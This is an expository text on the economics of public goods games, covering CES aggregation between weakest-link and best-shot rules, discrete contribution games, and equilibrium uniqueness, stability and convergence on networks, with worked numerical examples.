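Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the best equilibrium. Another approach is to take the limit of the CES game's unique equilibrium as ρ falls towards −∞. Each player's contribution stays at 8/(n + 1) as ρ falls, so with two players each gives 8/3 and gets a payoff of 14.2. With ten players, each gives 0.73 and gets 5.3, although the best equilibrium would still give them 16 each. Cornes and Hartley prove that for identical players the limit is worse than the best weakest-link equilibrium whenever that equilibrium leaves some private consumption, and that it gets worse as the group grows. For the payoff x^α·G, where x is private consumption and w is income, each player gives w/(αn + 1) in the limit, compared with w/(α + 1) in the best equilibrium.

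The gap comes from how G responds when one player cuts back from equal contributions. Under exact weakest-link, G falls by the full amount of the cut. Under a CES rule with a very negative ρ, a tiny cut reduces G by only about 1/n of the cut's size, so the player has much less reason to match the others, especially in a large group.

Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which each player knows only their own cost of contributing. They still find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

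### Why best responses jump above 1

When ρ is above 1 and others are already contributing, a player's first small contribution adds almost nothing to G but still reduces private consumption, so the payoff falls at first. Larger contributions are more productive, so if the others give little enough, the payoff then rises to a peak before falling again. The best response is either the contribution at that peak or nothing. Cornes and Hartley show that the player switches from one to the other at a critical level of the others' provision, as under best-shot.

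They prove this for Cobb–Douglas preferences, which means a payoff of the form x^α·G. The exponent α measures how much a player cares about private consumption. To find where the switch happens, let each player have an income of 1, so x = 1 − g and the stand-alone level is 1/(1 + α). Let h be the amount of the good that the others provide between them, so that G^ρ = g^ρ + h^ρ. At the critical level, the player's positive contribution g has to satisfy two conditions:

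- It is at the peak, so αG^ρ = (1 − g)·g^(ρ−1).
- It is no better than free-riding, so (1 − g)^α·G = h.

The first condition gives the player's share as

(g/G)^ρ = αg/(1 − g)

Raising the second to the power ρ and replacing h^ρ with G^ρ − g^ρ gives

(g/G)^ρ = 1 − (1 − g)^(αρ)

Setting the two expressions equal and multiplying by 1 − g gives an equation for the switching contribution:

(1 − g)^(αρ+1) = 1 − (1 + α)g

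The solution g = 0 can be ignored. The positive solution is the least a contributor will give in equilibrium, and the corresponding share, σ* = αg/(1 − g), is the smallest share a contributor can have. This minimum contribution shrinks to zero as ρ falls to 1, so the jump disappears under summation.

### How many players can contribute

The contributors' shares add up to 1 and each is at least σ*, so there are at most 1/σ* contributors. For identical players, Cornes and Hartley prove that if ρ is at least 1 + 1/α, any group up to that size can be the set of contributors. For each such group, there is exactly one equilibrium in which its members contribute and everyone else free-rides.

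| α | ρ | Switching contribution g | Minimum share σ* | Most contributors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.073 | 0.317 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.101 | 0.448 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.157 | 0.745 | 1 |

In the first row, the equation is (1 − g)³ = 1 − 2g, which simplifies to g² − 3g + 1 = 0. Two players cannot both contribute in equilibrium. If they did, each would give 1/3, so G would be √2/3, or 0.471, and each payoff would be 2/3 × 0.471 = 0.314. A player who stopped contributing would keep the whole income of 1 and benefit from the other's 1/3, for a payoff of 0.333. If only one player contributes, that player gives 1/2 and the free-rider's payoff is 0.5. Any contribution would lower the free-rider's payoff; giving 0.3, for example, would reduce it to 0.41.

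In the second row, where α = 4 and ρ = 1.25, k contributors each give 1/(4k + 1). The next table compares a contributor's payoff with what they would get if they stopped contributing.

| Contributors | Each gives | G | Contributor's payoff | Payoff from stopping |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.0819 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.1208 | 0.1111 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.185 | 0.1345 | 0.1339 |
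| 4 | 0.059 | 0.178 | 0.1399 | 0.1417 |

The third contributor only slightly prefers to keep contributing, and a fourth would prefer to stop. A group of ten has 175 pure equilibria: 10 with one contributor, 45 with two and 120 with three.

The amount of the good falls as more people contribute. More generally, Cornes and Hartley prove that when ρ is at least 1 + 1/α for every player, any smaller group drawn from a set of equilibrium contributors can also be the contributors in an equilibrium, and it provides more of the good. If three people are contributing, everyone except Anna would prefer that she contribute alone. The other two contributors' payoffs would rise from 0.1345 to 0.2 and the free riders' from 0.185 to 0.2, but Anna's would fall to 0.0819.

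If ρ is above 1 but below 1 + 1/α, the limit on the number of contributors still holds, and every group of contributors within that limit has at least one equilibrium. But a group can have more than one equilibrium, and adding a contributor can increase the amount of the good. With α = 1 and ρ = 1.5, for example, the amount is 0.5 with one contributor and 0.53 with two.

### Best-shot equilibria before the best-shot limit

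Cornes and Hartley show that, under Cobb–Douglas preferences, the CES equilibria are exactly the strict equilibria of the best-shot game once ρ exceeds some finite value, not only in the limit as ρ rises. An equilibrium is strict here if the contributor's stand-alone level is above, not equal to, every other player's critical level.

As ρ rises, the minimum share rises towards 1, and once it is above one half for every player, no two players can both contribute. A lone contributor of g provides G = g under every positive ρ, so that player faces the same decision as under best-shot and gives the stand-alone level. The other players' critical levels fall towards their best-shot values as ρ rises, so if the inequality is strict, they all prefer to free-ride once ρ is high enough.

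Ties are the exception. Suppose the incomes are 4 and 8 and the payoff is x × G. Under best-shot, the poorer player can be the sole contributor in equilibrium, giving 2 units, because the richer player gets 16 either by free-riding or by giving 4. For any finite ρ, the richer player's 4 units would combine with the poorer player's 2 to make more than 4, so the richer player would gain by contributing and this is no longer an equilibrium.

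With two incomes of 8, the change is complete once ρ passes about 1.71. If both players give 8/3, each has a payoff of 14.2 × 2^(1/ρ), while a player who switches to giving nothing gets 21.3. Equal contributions are therefore an equilibrium only up to a ρ of about 1.71. The equilibria with a lone contributor appear at about 1.25, so both kinds exist between these values. Above 1.71, only (4, 0) and (0, 4) remain. For high enough finite ρ, the earlier gift of 4 units from the expected contributor to the other player has the same effect as under best-shot, because the equilibria both before and after the gift match those under best-shot.

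### What depends on the preferences

The results for ρ below 1 and the lists of equilibria under exact weakest-link and exact best-shot hold for a wide range of preferences. Cornes and Hartley prove their results for finite ρ above 1 only for Cobb–Douglas preferences, and they warn that even the qualitative results become sensitive to the form of the payoff once the rule stops being concave. They conjecture that the best-shot result holds much more widely.

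*Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) extends one part of the analysis to a model in which team members divide their time between a shared task and leisure. The payoff is x^α·f(G), where f is a rising function that turns the team's output G into a grade. The paper shows that the best response still jumps if the logarithm of f is concave, which allows the S-shaped grading curve in its example.

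They then compute equilibria for two people, one who produces 0.3 units of work per unit of time and one who produces 0.8. The table shows the share of their time that each person spends on the task.

| | Easy grading | Hard grading |
|---|---:|---:|
| ρ = −500 | 57% and 21% | 60% and 23% |
| ρ = 1 | 0% and 45% | 33% and 75% |
| ρ = 500 | 0% and 45% | 0% and 82% |

At ρ = −500 the two produce almost the same amount of work, so the less skilled person spends more than twice as much time. At ρ = 500 only the more skilled person works. Under easy grading, summation gives nearly the same result, just as the results of the two rules matched when incomes were 4 and 12. The table lists one equilibrium for each case, but López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues note that at high ρ there is generally more than one possible contributor.

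### Weights by rank

The CES rule is not the only route from one extreme to the other. The rank weights described earlier are another, and Hirshleifer (1984), in *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, called the rules between summation and weakest-link "descending-weight social composition functions". With two players, such a rule can be written as

G = (smaller contribution) + v × (larger contribution)

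where v runs from 0 (weakest-link) to 1 (summation).

In the income-8 game, suppose both players give g. A player who gives slightly more raises G at the rate v, while one who gives slightly less lowers it at the rate 1. Neither change is worthwhile if g is between 8v/(1 + 2v) and 8/(2 + v). At v = 0 this is the weakest-link range from 0 to 4. At v = ½ it runs from 2 to 3.2, and at v = 1 it shrinks to the summation equilibrium of 8/3. Every rule with v below 1 therefore has a continuum of equilibria, whereas the CES rule has only one equilibrium in which any of the good is provided.

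This weakens the case for using the CES limit to choose among the weakest-link equilibria. As v falls to 0, the range of equilibria widens to include every weakest-link equilibrium. The choice of 8/3 depends on the CES rule being smooth where contributions are equal.

Giving the smaller contribution weight v and the larger one weight 1 produces a better-shot rule. Under this rule, the players never give equal amounts in equilibrium. At v = 0.8, one gives 3.2 and the other gives 2, or the reverse. At v = ½ and below, the equilibria are (4, 0) and (0, 4), as under best-shot. So here too, at least for this payoff, the equilibria match those of best-shot before v reaches 0, where the rule itself becomes best-shot.

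### Contributions in whole units

Arce and Sandler study the same families with small tables of numbers instead of a formula. Two players each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. Each player's benefit, before subtracting their own cost, is as follows.

| Units given | Weaker-link, weakly diminishing returns | Weaker-link, strongly diminishing returns | Better-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
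| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The first weaker-link game has seven pure equilibria. In three of them, the players match each other at 0, 1 or 2 units. In two others, one player gives 1 and the other free-rides. In the remaining two, one player gives 2 and the other gives 1, which Arce and Sandler call easy-riding. The better-shot game has four pure equilibria, in which one player gives 2 and the other gives 0 or 1.

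Many of these equilibria depend on exact ties. In the first game, a player facing a contribution of 1 gets a net payoff of 2 from every choice. If each unit cost 1.9 instead of 2, the only equilibrium would be for both players to give 2. If each unit cost 2.1, the only equilibrium would be for both to give nothing. In the better-shot game, the lower cost would leave only the easy-riding equilibria, and the higher cost only the free-riding ones. The variety of equilibria is therefore weaker evidence about weaker-link and better-shot goods in general than it first appears.

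The second weaker-link game has no such ties at its equilibria. One player gives 1 and nets 1, while the other gives nothing and nets 3, though both would net 4 if they each gave 2. Diminishing returns can thus produce free-riding even when the smaller contribution is more productive.

Arce and Sandler propose that a treaty organisation could improve on this by giving the players instructions. It picks one of three plans with equal probability, asking both players for 2 units, player 1 for 2 and player 2 for 1, or the reverse. Each player learns only their own instruction. A player told to give 1 knows that the other will give 2, and 1 is then the best response. A player told to give 2 doesn't know whether the other will give 1 or 2, and expects a payoff of 3.25 from giving 2, 1 or nothing. Nobody gains by disobeying, so the scheme is a correlated equilibrium, but it relies on players obeying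 when they are indifferent. Each player expects about 3.67 overall, more than even the free-rider gets without the scheme.

Adding a third player to this game creates equilibria in which two players give 2 and the third gives 1, while the equilibria in which only one player contributes, giving 1, remain. Total contributions can therefore rise from one unit to five. In the income-8 game with a CES rule below 1, by contrast, each player gives less as the group grows. Arce and Sandler's third player makes a large difference because, in their table, that player's first unit raises everyone's benefit from 8 to 12 when the other two give 2 each.

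## Summation on a network

In the network model of Bramoullé and Kranton, where players benefit only from their own and their direct neighbours' contributions, everyone values the good in the same way and each unit costs the same amount c. If Sᵢ is the total that player i's neighbours contribute, then

payoff of i = b(gᵢ + Sᵢ) − c × gᵢ

The benefit b rises with the amount enjoyed, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Player i keeps contributing until the next unit would be worth exactly c. The total at which this happens is the stand-alone level, and it is convenient to measure contributions in units that make it equal to 1. The best response is then

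gᵢ = 1 − Sᵢ if Sᵢ is below 1, and 0 otherwise

As in Varian's model, each player has a fixed target for the total and tops it up if the others fall short. In equilibrium, every contributor therefore enjoys a total of exactly 1, and only free-riders can enjoy more.

### Triangles, rings and kites

An equilibrium is specialised if each player contributes either 1 or nothing, and distributed if everyone contributes something. Equilibria that are neither are called hybrid.

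In a triangle, all three players are linked, so they are in effect a single group and enjoy the same total. In equilibrium that total must be 1, but the players can split it in any way. For example, one player can give everything, each can give 1/3, or two can give 1/4 and 3/4 while the third free-rides. There is therefore a continuum of equilibria, as there was in Varian's model when players tied for the highest target.

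In a ring of four players, players 1 and 3 both have players 2 and 4 as neighbours. If either player 1 or player 3 gives nothing, players 2 and 4 must be giving at least 1 between them, so the other gives nothing too. Players 2 and 4 then receive nothing from their neighbours and give 1 each. By the same reasoning, if player 2 or player 4 gives nothing, players 1 and 3 give 1 each. If everyone contributes, each player and their two neighbours must give exactly 1 in total, which is possible only if all four give 1/3. So there are three equilibria.

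| Contributions of players 1 to 4 | Amounts enjoyed | Total contributed |
|---|---|---:|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4/3 |

The free-riders in the first two rows each get twice the stand-alone level. The two contributors are not linked, so neither can rely on the other, and each free-rider benefits from both.

A network can have both a continuum of equilibria and an isolated equilibrium, meaning one with no others close to it. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, give the example of a kite, in which players 2, 3 and 4 form a triangle and player 1 is linked only to player 2. In the isolated equilibrium, player 2 gives 1 and the others free-ride. In the continuum, player 2 gives nothing, player 1 gives 1, and players 3 and 4 split another 1 in any way. If they split it equally,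 the equilibrium is hybrid.

Bramoullé and Kranton prove that every network has at least one specialised equilibrium. The contributors in such an equilibrium form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are linked and everyone else is linked to at least one of them.

### Whether the group gains from specialisation

In the ring, a specialised equilibrium costs 2c in total and the distributed one costs 4c/3. For the extra 2c/3, two free-riders each get a second unit. The group is better off with specialisation if that second unit is worth more than c/3 to each of them. Its value is always less than c, but it can be above or below c/3.

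For example, let c = 1 and b(X) = 2√X, which gives a stand-alone level of 1. Under specialisation, each contributor gets a payoff of 1 and each free-rider gets 2.83, for a total of 7.66. When everyone gives 1/3, each player gets 1.67, for a total of 6.67. Specialisation therefore gives the higher total here but leaves the two contributors worse off. If benefits levelled off quickly after the first unit, the distributed equilibrium would have the higher total.

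Specialisation benefits the group most when a few contributors reach many people. In a star, for example, one player in the centre is linked to three others (the leaves), who are not linked to each other. Either the centre alone gives 1 or each leaf does. If the leaves contribute, the centre enjoys two more units than if it contributes alone, but those units cost the group 2c. They are worth less than 2c to the centre and benefit nobody else, so the group is always better off when only the centre contributes.

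*Play on networks 1* (2005), a set of lecture slides on the model, shows that even this equilibrium provides too little, because contributors again ignore their neighbours' gains.

### When a neighbour's unit counts for less

Someone else's contribution may be a poor substitute for one's own. A neighbour's garden is pleasant to look at, but not as useful as having one. Bramoullé, Kranton and D’Amours (2010), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, a paper published in its final form in 2014, let each unit from a neighbour count as δ units, where δ is between 0 and 1. The best response becomes

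gᵢ = 1 − δSᵢ if δSᵢ is below 1, and 0 otherwise

At δ = 0 everyone gives the stand-alone level, and at δ = 1 the model is the original one.

To find the equilibria, the paper uses a potential function, a single function P of everyone's contributions:

P = (sum over players of gᵢ − gᵢ²/2) − δ × (sum over links of gᵢ × gⱼ)

Here i and j are the two players at the ends of a link. If only gᵢ changes, P changes at the rate 1 − gᵢ − δSᵢ. This rate is zero exactly when gᵢ tops up the neighbours' δSᵢ to 1, and it is negative at gᵢ = 0 if δSᵢ already exceeds 1. Each player's best response is therefore the contribution that maximises P, given what the others do. This makes it possible to analyse many separate decisions by studying the shape of a single function, although P is not the group's welfare and no player is trying to maximise it.

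If the surface is a dome, it has one peak and the game has one equilibrium. Otherwise it can have several peaks, as well as saddle points, where no single player can raise P but several players moving together can.

### The lowest eigenvalue

Whether the surface is a dome depends on the network and on δ. Suppose each player i changes their contribution by a small amount vᵢ. The curvature of P in that direction depends on the ratio

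2 × (sum over links of vᵢ × vⱼ) / (sum over players of vᵢ²)

The smallest value this ratio can take is the lowest eigenvalue of the network, λ, which is negative for any network with at least one link. P is a dome if 1 + δλ is above zero. Bramoullé and colleagues thus prove that there is a unique equilibrium whenever

δ < −1/λ

Their main example has six players, three on each side, with everyone linked to all three players on the other side (a complete bipartite network). The ratio is lowest when one side raises its contributions by 1 and the other lowers them by 1. Each of the nine links then adds −1 to the numerator twice, so λ = −18/6 = −3 and the threshold is δ = 1/3.

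Players on the same side have the same neighbours, so they all give the same amount. Let x and y be the amounts given by each player on the two sides. If both are positive, then x = 1 − 3δy and y = 1 − 3δx. Subtracting gives x − y = 3δ(x − y), so x and y must be equal unless δ = 1/3. Everyone then gives 1/(1 + 3δ). If one side gives nothing, each player on the other side gives 1, and this is an equilibrium only if each free-rider receives at least 1 from the other side, so 3δ ≥ 1. There is therefore one equilibrium when δ < 1/3 and three when δ > 1/3. At δ = 1/2, either all six players give 0.4, or each player on one side gives 1 and the others give nothing.

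| Network | Lowest eigenvalue | Unique equilibrium guaranteed for δ below |
|---|---:|---:|
| Triangle | −1 | 1 |
| Line of four | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Star with three leaves | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| Ring of four | −2 | 0.50 |
| Prism (two triangles joined by three links) | −2 | 0.50 |
| Two sides of three, fully linked across | −3 | 0.33 |

The last two networks both have six players with three neighbours each, but the links are arranged differently. If one player in the two-sided network gives a little more, all three neighbours cut back by δ times that amount. In the prism, two of those neighbours are linked to each other, so each one's cut gives the other a reason to cut less. Triangles therefore dampen a change in contributions, while links between two separate sides amplify it. For a given number of players, the lowest eigenvalue is most negative when the network is complete bipartite with sides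 as equal as possible.

The condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not always necessary. In the star, the centre gives nothing once δ reaches 1/3, because the three leaves giving 1 each provide enough. This is the only equilibrium for every δ from there up to 1, although the condition guarantees uniqueness only below 0.58. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, however, the condition is also necessary, because an equilibrium with equal contributions always exists and others appear once δ reaches the threshold.

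Above the threshold, there is always an equilibrium in which somebody contributes nothing. This is because P curves upwards in some direction, so its maximum must be on the boundary, where at least one contribution is zero.

The same condition explains why summation had only one equilibrium in the income-8 game. On a network, a player's best response in that game is 4 − Sᵢ/2. If contributions are measured in units of 4, the amount a player would give alone, this is the best response above with δ = ½, even though a neighbour's unit is as good as one's own. In a single group everyone is linked, so λ is −1, the threshold is 1, and the equilibrium is unique. In the six-player two-sided network, the same players with the same incomes would have three equilibria. In one, everyone gives 1.6. In the other two, each player on one side gives 4 and the other side gives nothing. The uniqueness that Bergstrom,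 Blume and Varian proved therefore depends on everyone sharing the same good.

### Totals, and the number of equilibria

At any equilibrium, P is half of the total contributed, so the equilibrium where P is highest also has the largest total. Raising δ lowers P, or leaves it unchanged, for any given contributions, so the largest equilibrium total never rises with δ. In the ring, this total falls from 4 at δ = 0 to 2.67 at δ = ¼ and 2 at δ = ½, and stays at 2 for larger δ.

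Bramoullé and colleagues also show that if the contributors in one equilibrium are a subset of those in another, the smaller set gives at least as much in total. In the ring, for example, two contributors give 2 in total, while four give 4/3 in total. A similar pattern appeared for better-shot goods because of the aggregation rule, but in this case the rule is always summation and the pattern comes from who can benefit from whom.

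One way to find every equilibrium is to take each possible set of contributors, solve the linear equations that bring each member up to 1, and check that no contribution is negative and that everyone outside the set receives enough. This is laborious because the number of sets doubles with each additional player. In a random network of 20 players, Bramoullé and colleagues found one equilibrium at δ = 0.15, three at 0.35 and 31 at 0.55.

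A player's position in the network only partly predicts their contribution. When δ is below 1, a player who has all of another player's neighbours and more never gives more than that player. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, note that little is known about the general relationship between position and contribution once δ is large enough for some players to give nothing.

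### Small disturbances

One way to narrow down the equilibria is to keep only the stable ones. An equilibrium is stable if the players' responses bring them back to it after any small enough change in contributions.

At δ = 1, the star has an equilibrium in which each leaf gives 1. If one leaf gives 0.99 instead, the centre still receives 2.99 and has no reason to contribute, so the leaf returns to 1. If instead only the centre contributes and its contribution slips to 0.99, each leaf makes up the missing 0.01. The centre now receives 0.03 and cuts its contribution to 0.97, so each leaf gives 0.03. If the centre and the leaves keep responding in turn, the centre's contribution falls to 0.91, 0.73, 0.19 and then zero, and the leaves end up giving 1 each. The equilibrium in which only the centre contributes, which was better for the group, is therefore unstable.

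At δ = 1, an equilibrium is stable if and only if it is specialised and every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours. A free-rider with only one contributing neighbour receives exactly 1, so any cut by that neighbour makes the free-rider start contributing. The ring's two specialised equilibria are stable, but its distributed equilibrium is not. If players 1 and 3 each give 0.01 more than in the distributed equilibrium, players 2 and 4 each cut back by 0.02. Players 1 and 3 then raise their contributions to 0.04 above the original level, and the gap keeps growing.

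For other values of δ, Bramoullé and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to the contributors alone. If no free-rider is exactly on the verge of contributing, an equilibrium is stable if and only if δ is below −1/λ for the network without the free-riders. This condition sets no limit on δ when the contributors have no links to each other. When everyone contributes, it is the same as the earlier condition for uniqueness, so apart from borderline values of δ, such an equilibrium is stable only if it is the only one. In the 20-player network, two of the three equilibria at δ = 0.35 are stable, as are seven of the 31 at δ = 0.55.

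These results depend on how people adjust. In Bramoullé and Kranton's original model, all players jump to their best responses at once, whereas in the model of Bramoullé and colleagues, each player moves gradually towards theirs. In a triangle with δ = 0.9, the only equilibrium is for each player to give 0.36. If all three give slightly more than that and then jump together, each ends up below 0.36 by 1.8 times the original excess, and they overshoot further with every jump. With gradual adjustment they return to 0.36. Gradual adjustment always raises P until the players reach an equilibrium, so the stable equilibria are local peaks of P. I find gradual adjustment more convincing for neighbours who can see what the others are doing, since simultaneous jumps require everyone to keep repeating the same mistake.

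### Stable sets of equilibria

In a triangle at δ = 1, no single equilibrium is stable. If each player gives 1/3 and one drops to 0.32, another can make up the difference, and the new split is also an equilibrium, so the players have no reason to return to the old one. But the total does return to 1. Bervoets and Faure therefore ask whether a whole connected set of equilibria is stable, meaning that after a small disturbance the players return to some point in the set.

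Bervoets and Faure found that four of the six connected networks with four players, and 99.5% of the 11.7 million with ten, satisfy a sufficient condition for having a continuum of equilibria at δ = 1. These counts are lower bounds, and they apply only when δ is exactly 1. Bramoullé and colleagues show that for any network, the number of equilibria is finite for all but a finite number of values of δ. In the triangle, the continuum disappears as soon as δ falls below 1, and each player then gives 1/(1 + 2δ).

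For δ = 1, Bervoets and Faure find that a connected set of equilibria is stable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it contains at least one specialised equilibrium. Second, in every specialised equilibrium it contains, any two free-riders who have the same contributor as their only contributing neighbour are linked to each other.

The reason for the test is that linked free-riders together replace a missing contribution. If a contributor cuts back by 0.01 and the two people who depend on them are linked, those two need to give only 0.01 between them. The total is unchanged, and the players are still in the set. If the two are not linked, each has to give 0.01, so the contributor receives 0.02 and cuts back further, as happened in the star.

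In the kite, the equilibrium in which only player 2 contributes fails the test, because players 1, 3 and 4 all depend on player 2 and player 1 is not linked to the other two. The test is passed by the continuum of equilibria in which player 1 gives 1 and players 3 and 4 together give another 1. At either end of the continuum, the only free-rider with a single contributing neighbour is whichever of players 3 and 4 gives nothing, and these two are linked. The test therefore predicts that player 2 will free-ride entirely, but not how players 3 and 4 will divide their contribution.

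Every network has at least one stable set. The proof starts from a specialised equilibrium with as many contributors as possible. No contributor in it can have two unlinked dependants, because replacing the contributor with those two would give a specialised equilibrium with at least one more contributor. Earlier work found no stable outcome in many networks because it examined only single equilibria.

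A network can still have more than one stable set. The ring is the only connected four-player network with two. About a third of ten-player networks have two or more, and a few have six. Stability rules out many equilibria, but when a network has more than one stable set, the outcome still depends on where the players start.

### How long adjustment takes

A stable equilibrium is a useful prediction only if people reach it in a reasonable time. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study a process in which one randomly chosen player at a time switches to their best response. Close to a stable equilibrium where every free-rider has more than enough, each step shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of about

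1 − (1 + δλ)/n

where n is the number of players and λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the contributors' network. The same quantity that determines stability therefore also determines speed. As δ approaches the value at which the equilibrium becomes unstable, 1 + δλ approaches zero and adjustment becomes arbitrarily slow.

The case of two linked players shows how large the effect can be. In equilibrium each gives 1/(1 + δ), and every time they alternate, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by δ. Reducing that distance to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 44 rounds at δ = 0.9 and about 460 at δ = 0.99, where a round has as many steps as there are players. At δ = 1, any split of 1 is an equilibrium, so the players reach one as soon as the first of them responds.

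The eigenvalues of the whole network are not enough to predict how quickly play converges. A star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one player with no links, but in simulations convergence slowed sharply near δ = ½ only in the ring. Everyone in the ring contributes until δ reaches ½, where that equilibrium loses its stability. In the star, the centre stops contributing at δ = ¼, and the leaves are not linked to one another, so a change by one does not spread to the others.

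Adjustment can also stall near a point that is not an equilibrium. This can happen on a line of five players with δ = 0.99 if the middle player starts out giving nothing. Players 1 and 2 slowly approach contributions of about 0.503 each, as do players 4 and 5. Meanwhile, players 2 and 4 may give slightly more than that, so the middle player keeps free-riding. Once both are close to 0.503, the middle player receives only about 0.995 and starts to contribute. The other players then adjust, and all five move to the equilibrium, in which players 1, 3 and 5 give 1 each. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. In 10,000 simulated runs on the five-player line, about 21% converged slowly in this way.

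In larger networks, one reshuffle can set off another. Stopping a simulation as soon as contributions have almost settled can therefore give the wrong set of contributors, and an observer of a real group could make the same mistake. Convergence is usually quick when δ is well below the threshold under which the equilibrium is unique. Long delays arise mainly at higher values of δ, where there are several equilibria and a theory of adjustment is most needed to determine which one the group reaches.

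### Rising costs and unequal players

So far everyone has had the same benefit function and a constant cost per unit. Letting stand-alone levels differ shifts the surface P without changing its curvature, so the eigenvalue conditions for uniqueness and stability stay the same.

*Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (Cheng, Deng and Ma, 2025) allows convex costs, meaning that each additional unit a player contributes costs more than the last. For example, the first hour of work on an online encyclopedia article may be easy, while the tenth requires specialist research. Players can also have different benefits and costs, links can differ in strength, and a contribution can harm a neighbour.

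A pure equilibrium always exists if contributions have an upper limit. When costs are strictly convex, each player has a single best response that changes continuously with the others' contributions, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of contributions that are all best responses to each other. When some costs are not strictly convex, one can add a small quadratic cost, find an equilibrium, and let the added cost shrink to zero.

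Cheng and colleagues show that specialised equilibria can exist even when rising costs make it expensive for one person to do all the work. In the ring, suppose no player can give more than 1. Two opposite players giving 1 each is an equilibrium if each contributor's marginal benefit is at least their marginal cost, and if the marginal benefit to a free-rider, who already receives 2 units, is no more than the marginal cost of starting to contribute.

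How steeply costs must rise to remove these equilibria can be worked out when benefits and costs are quadratic. Suppose the value of a little more of the good falls by 1 for each unit a player enjoys, and the cost of contributing a little more rises by s for each unit the player gives. If the neighbours give one more unit, the player cuts back by only 1/(1 + s), because contributing less also makes the next unit cheaper. Rising costs therefore have the same effect on best responses as a lower δ, with

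δ = 1/(1 + s)

The ring has a unique equilibrium when δ is below ½, so the specialised equilibria disappear once s is above 1. In the six-player two-sided network, they disappear only when s is above 2.

Cheng and colleagues give three sufficient conditions for uniqueness in their more general model. Roughly, there is a unique equilibrium if the players have little effect on one another, if they are close to being a single group with similar benefits and sufficiently convex costs, or if the matrix of link strengths is close to positive definite and benefits curve much more than costs. (A matrix is positive definite when it passes the same kind of test that made P a dome.)

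These conditions can be strict. In one application, each player benefits from an average of about one other player, chosen at random, and links can run in one direction only. For 100 players, the theorem of Cheng and colleagues guarantees uniqueness with probability at least one half if s is above about 50. This threshold grows with the square root of the number of players, although they expect that a better proof could reduce the growth to a power of the logarithm. When links run both ways, the eigenvalue condition is much less strict, requiring only that s be above −λ − 1, which is never more than the largest number of neighbours minus one.

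They also calculate the effect of giving a player a small amount of the good for free. Suppose two players have constant costs, both contribute, and each unit from one counts as half a unit for the other. If player 1 receives 0.03 units for free, player 1 contributes 0.04 less and player 2 contributes 0.02 more. Both still enjoy exactly 1 unit, so player 1 saves more than the gift was worth and player 2 is worse off.

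## Best-shot on a network

Under summation, neighbours can share the cost of a good or leave the work to some of them. Under best-shot they cannot share it, and the reason is easiest to see with an indivisible good. Each player either provides the good, at a cost c between 0 and 1, or does not. A player's payoff is

- 1 − c if they contribute
- 1 if they do not contribute but at least one neighbour does
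- 0 if neither they nor any neighbour contributes

A player's best response is therefore to contribute if no neighbour does and to free-ride otherwise. If everyone is linked to everyone else, the game is the volunteer's dilemma.

### Who contributes

In a pure equilibrium, the contributors form a maximal independent set, as they did in the specialised equilibria under summation. No two contributors are linked, because if they were, either could stop contributing and raise their payoff from 1 − c to 1. Every free-rider is linked to a contributor, because otherwise they could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 − c by contributing.

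The converse is also true. Suppose the members of a maximal independent set contribute and nobody else does. A contributor has no contributing neighbour, so stopping would lower their payoff from 1 − c to 0. A free-rider already gets 1, which is the most anyone can get. Nobody gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

Every network has at least one such set. To build one, choose any player to contribute, let that player's neighbours free-ride, and repeat with the remaining players until none are left.

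### When players choose how much to give

Now suppose the good is divisible, each unit costs c, and each player benefits from the largest contribution among their own and their neighbours'. As in a single group, a player's best response is to contribute the stand-alone level if every neighbour contributes less than a critical level, and nothing if at least one neighbour contributes more.

With the benefit from the ring example, b(X) = 2√X, and c = 1, the stand-alone level is 1. A player who gives 1 unit gets a payoff of 2 − 1 = 1. A player who free-rides on a neighbour's M units gets 2√M, which is more than 1 when M is above the critical level of ¼.

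Every equilibrium contribution is therefore 0 or 1, and the earlier argument applies. Ghosh and Kundu, in the preliminary draft *Public Goods in Networks*, prove that the pure equilibria are exactly those in which the members of a maximal independent set give the stand-alone level and everyone else gives nothing. These are also the specialised equilibria of the summation game with the same benefits and costs. The summation game's other equilibria are not equilibria under best-shot.

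| Network | Pure equilibria under summation | Under best-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | A continuum | 3, with one contributor each |
| Ring of four | 3 | 2, with two opposite contributors |
| Kite | 1 isolated equilibrium and a continuum | 3 |
| Star with three leaves | 2 | 2 |

In the triangle, two players can no longer split a unit, because if each gives half a unit, they get only half a unit. In the ring, equal sharing fails because a player who stops giving 1/3 still gets the 1/3 that a neighbour gives.

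Ghosh and Kundu show that rising marginal costs, which can remove specialised equilibria under summation, do not remove them under best-shot. Contributions do not add up under best-shot, so two people cannot replace one person's contribution by each providing half, even though splitting the work would cost less.

When a neighbour's unit counts for only δ units, the best-shot equilibria change abruptly at a threshold value of δ. With the benefit above, the threshold is ¼. Everyone gives 1 if δ is below it, and the equilibria are again the maximal independent sets if δ is above it. In the six-player two-sided network at δ = 0.3, the only equilibrium under summation has all six players giving the same amount, while best-shot has two equilibria, and in each only the players on one side contribute.

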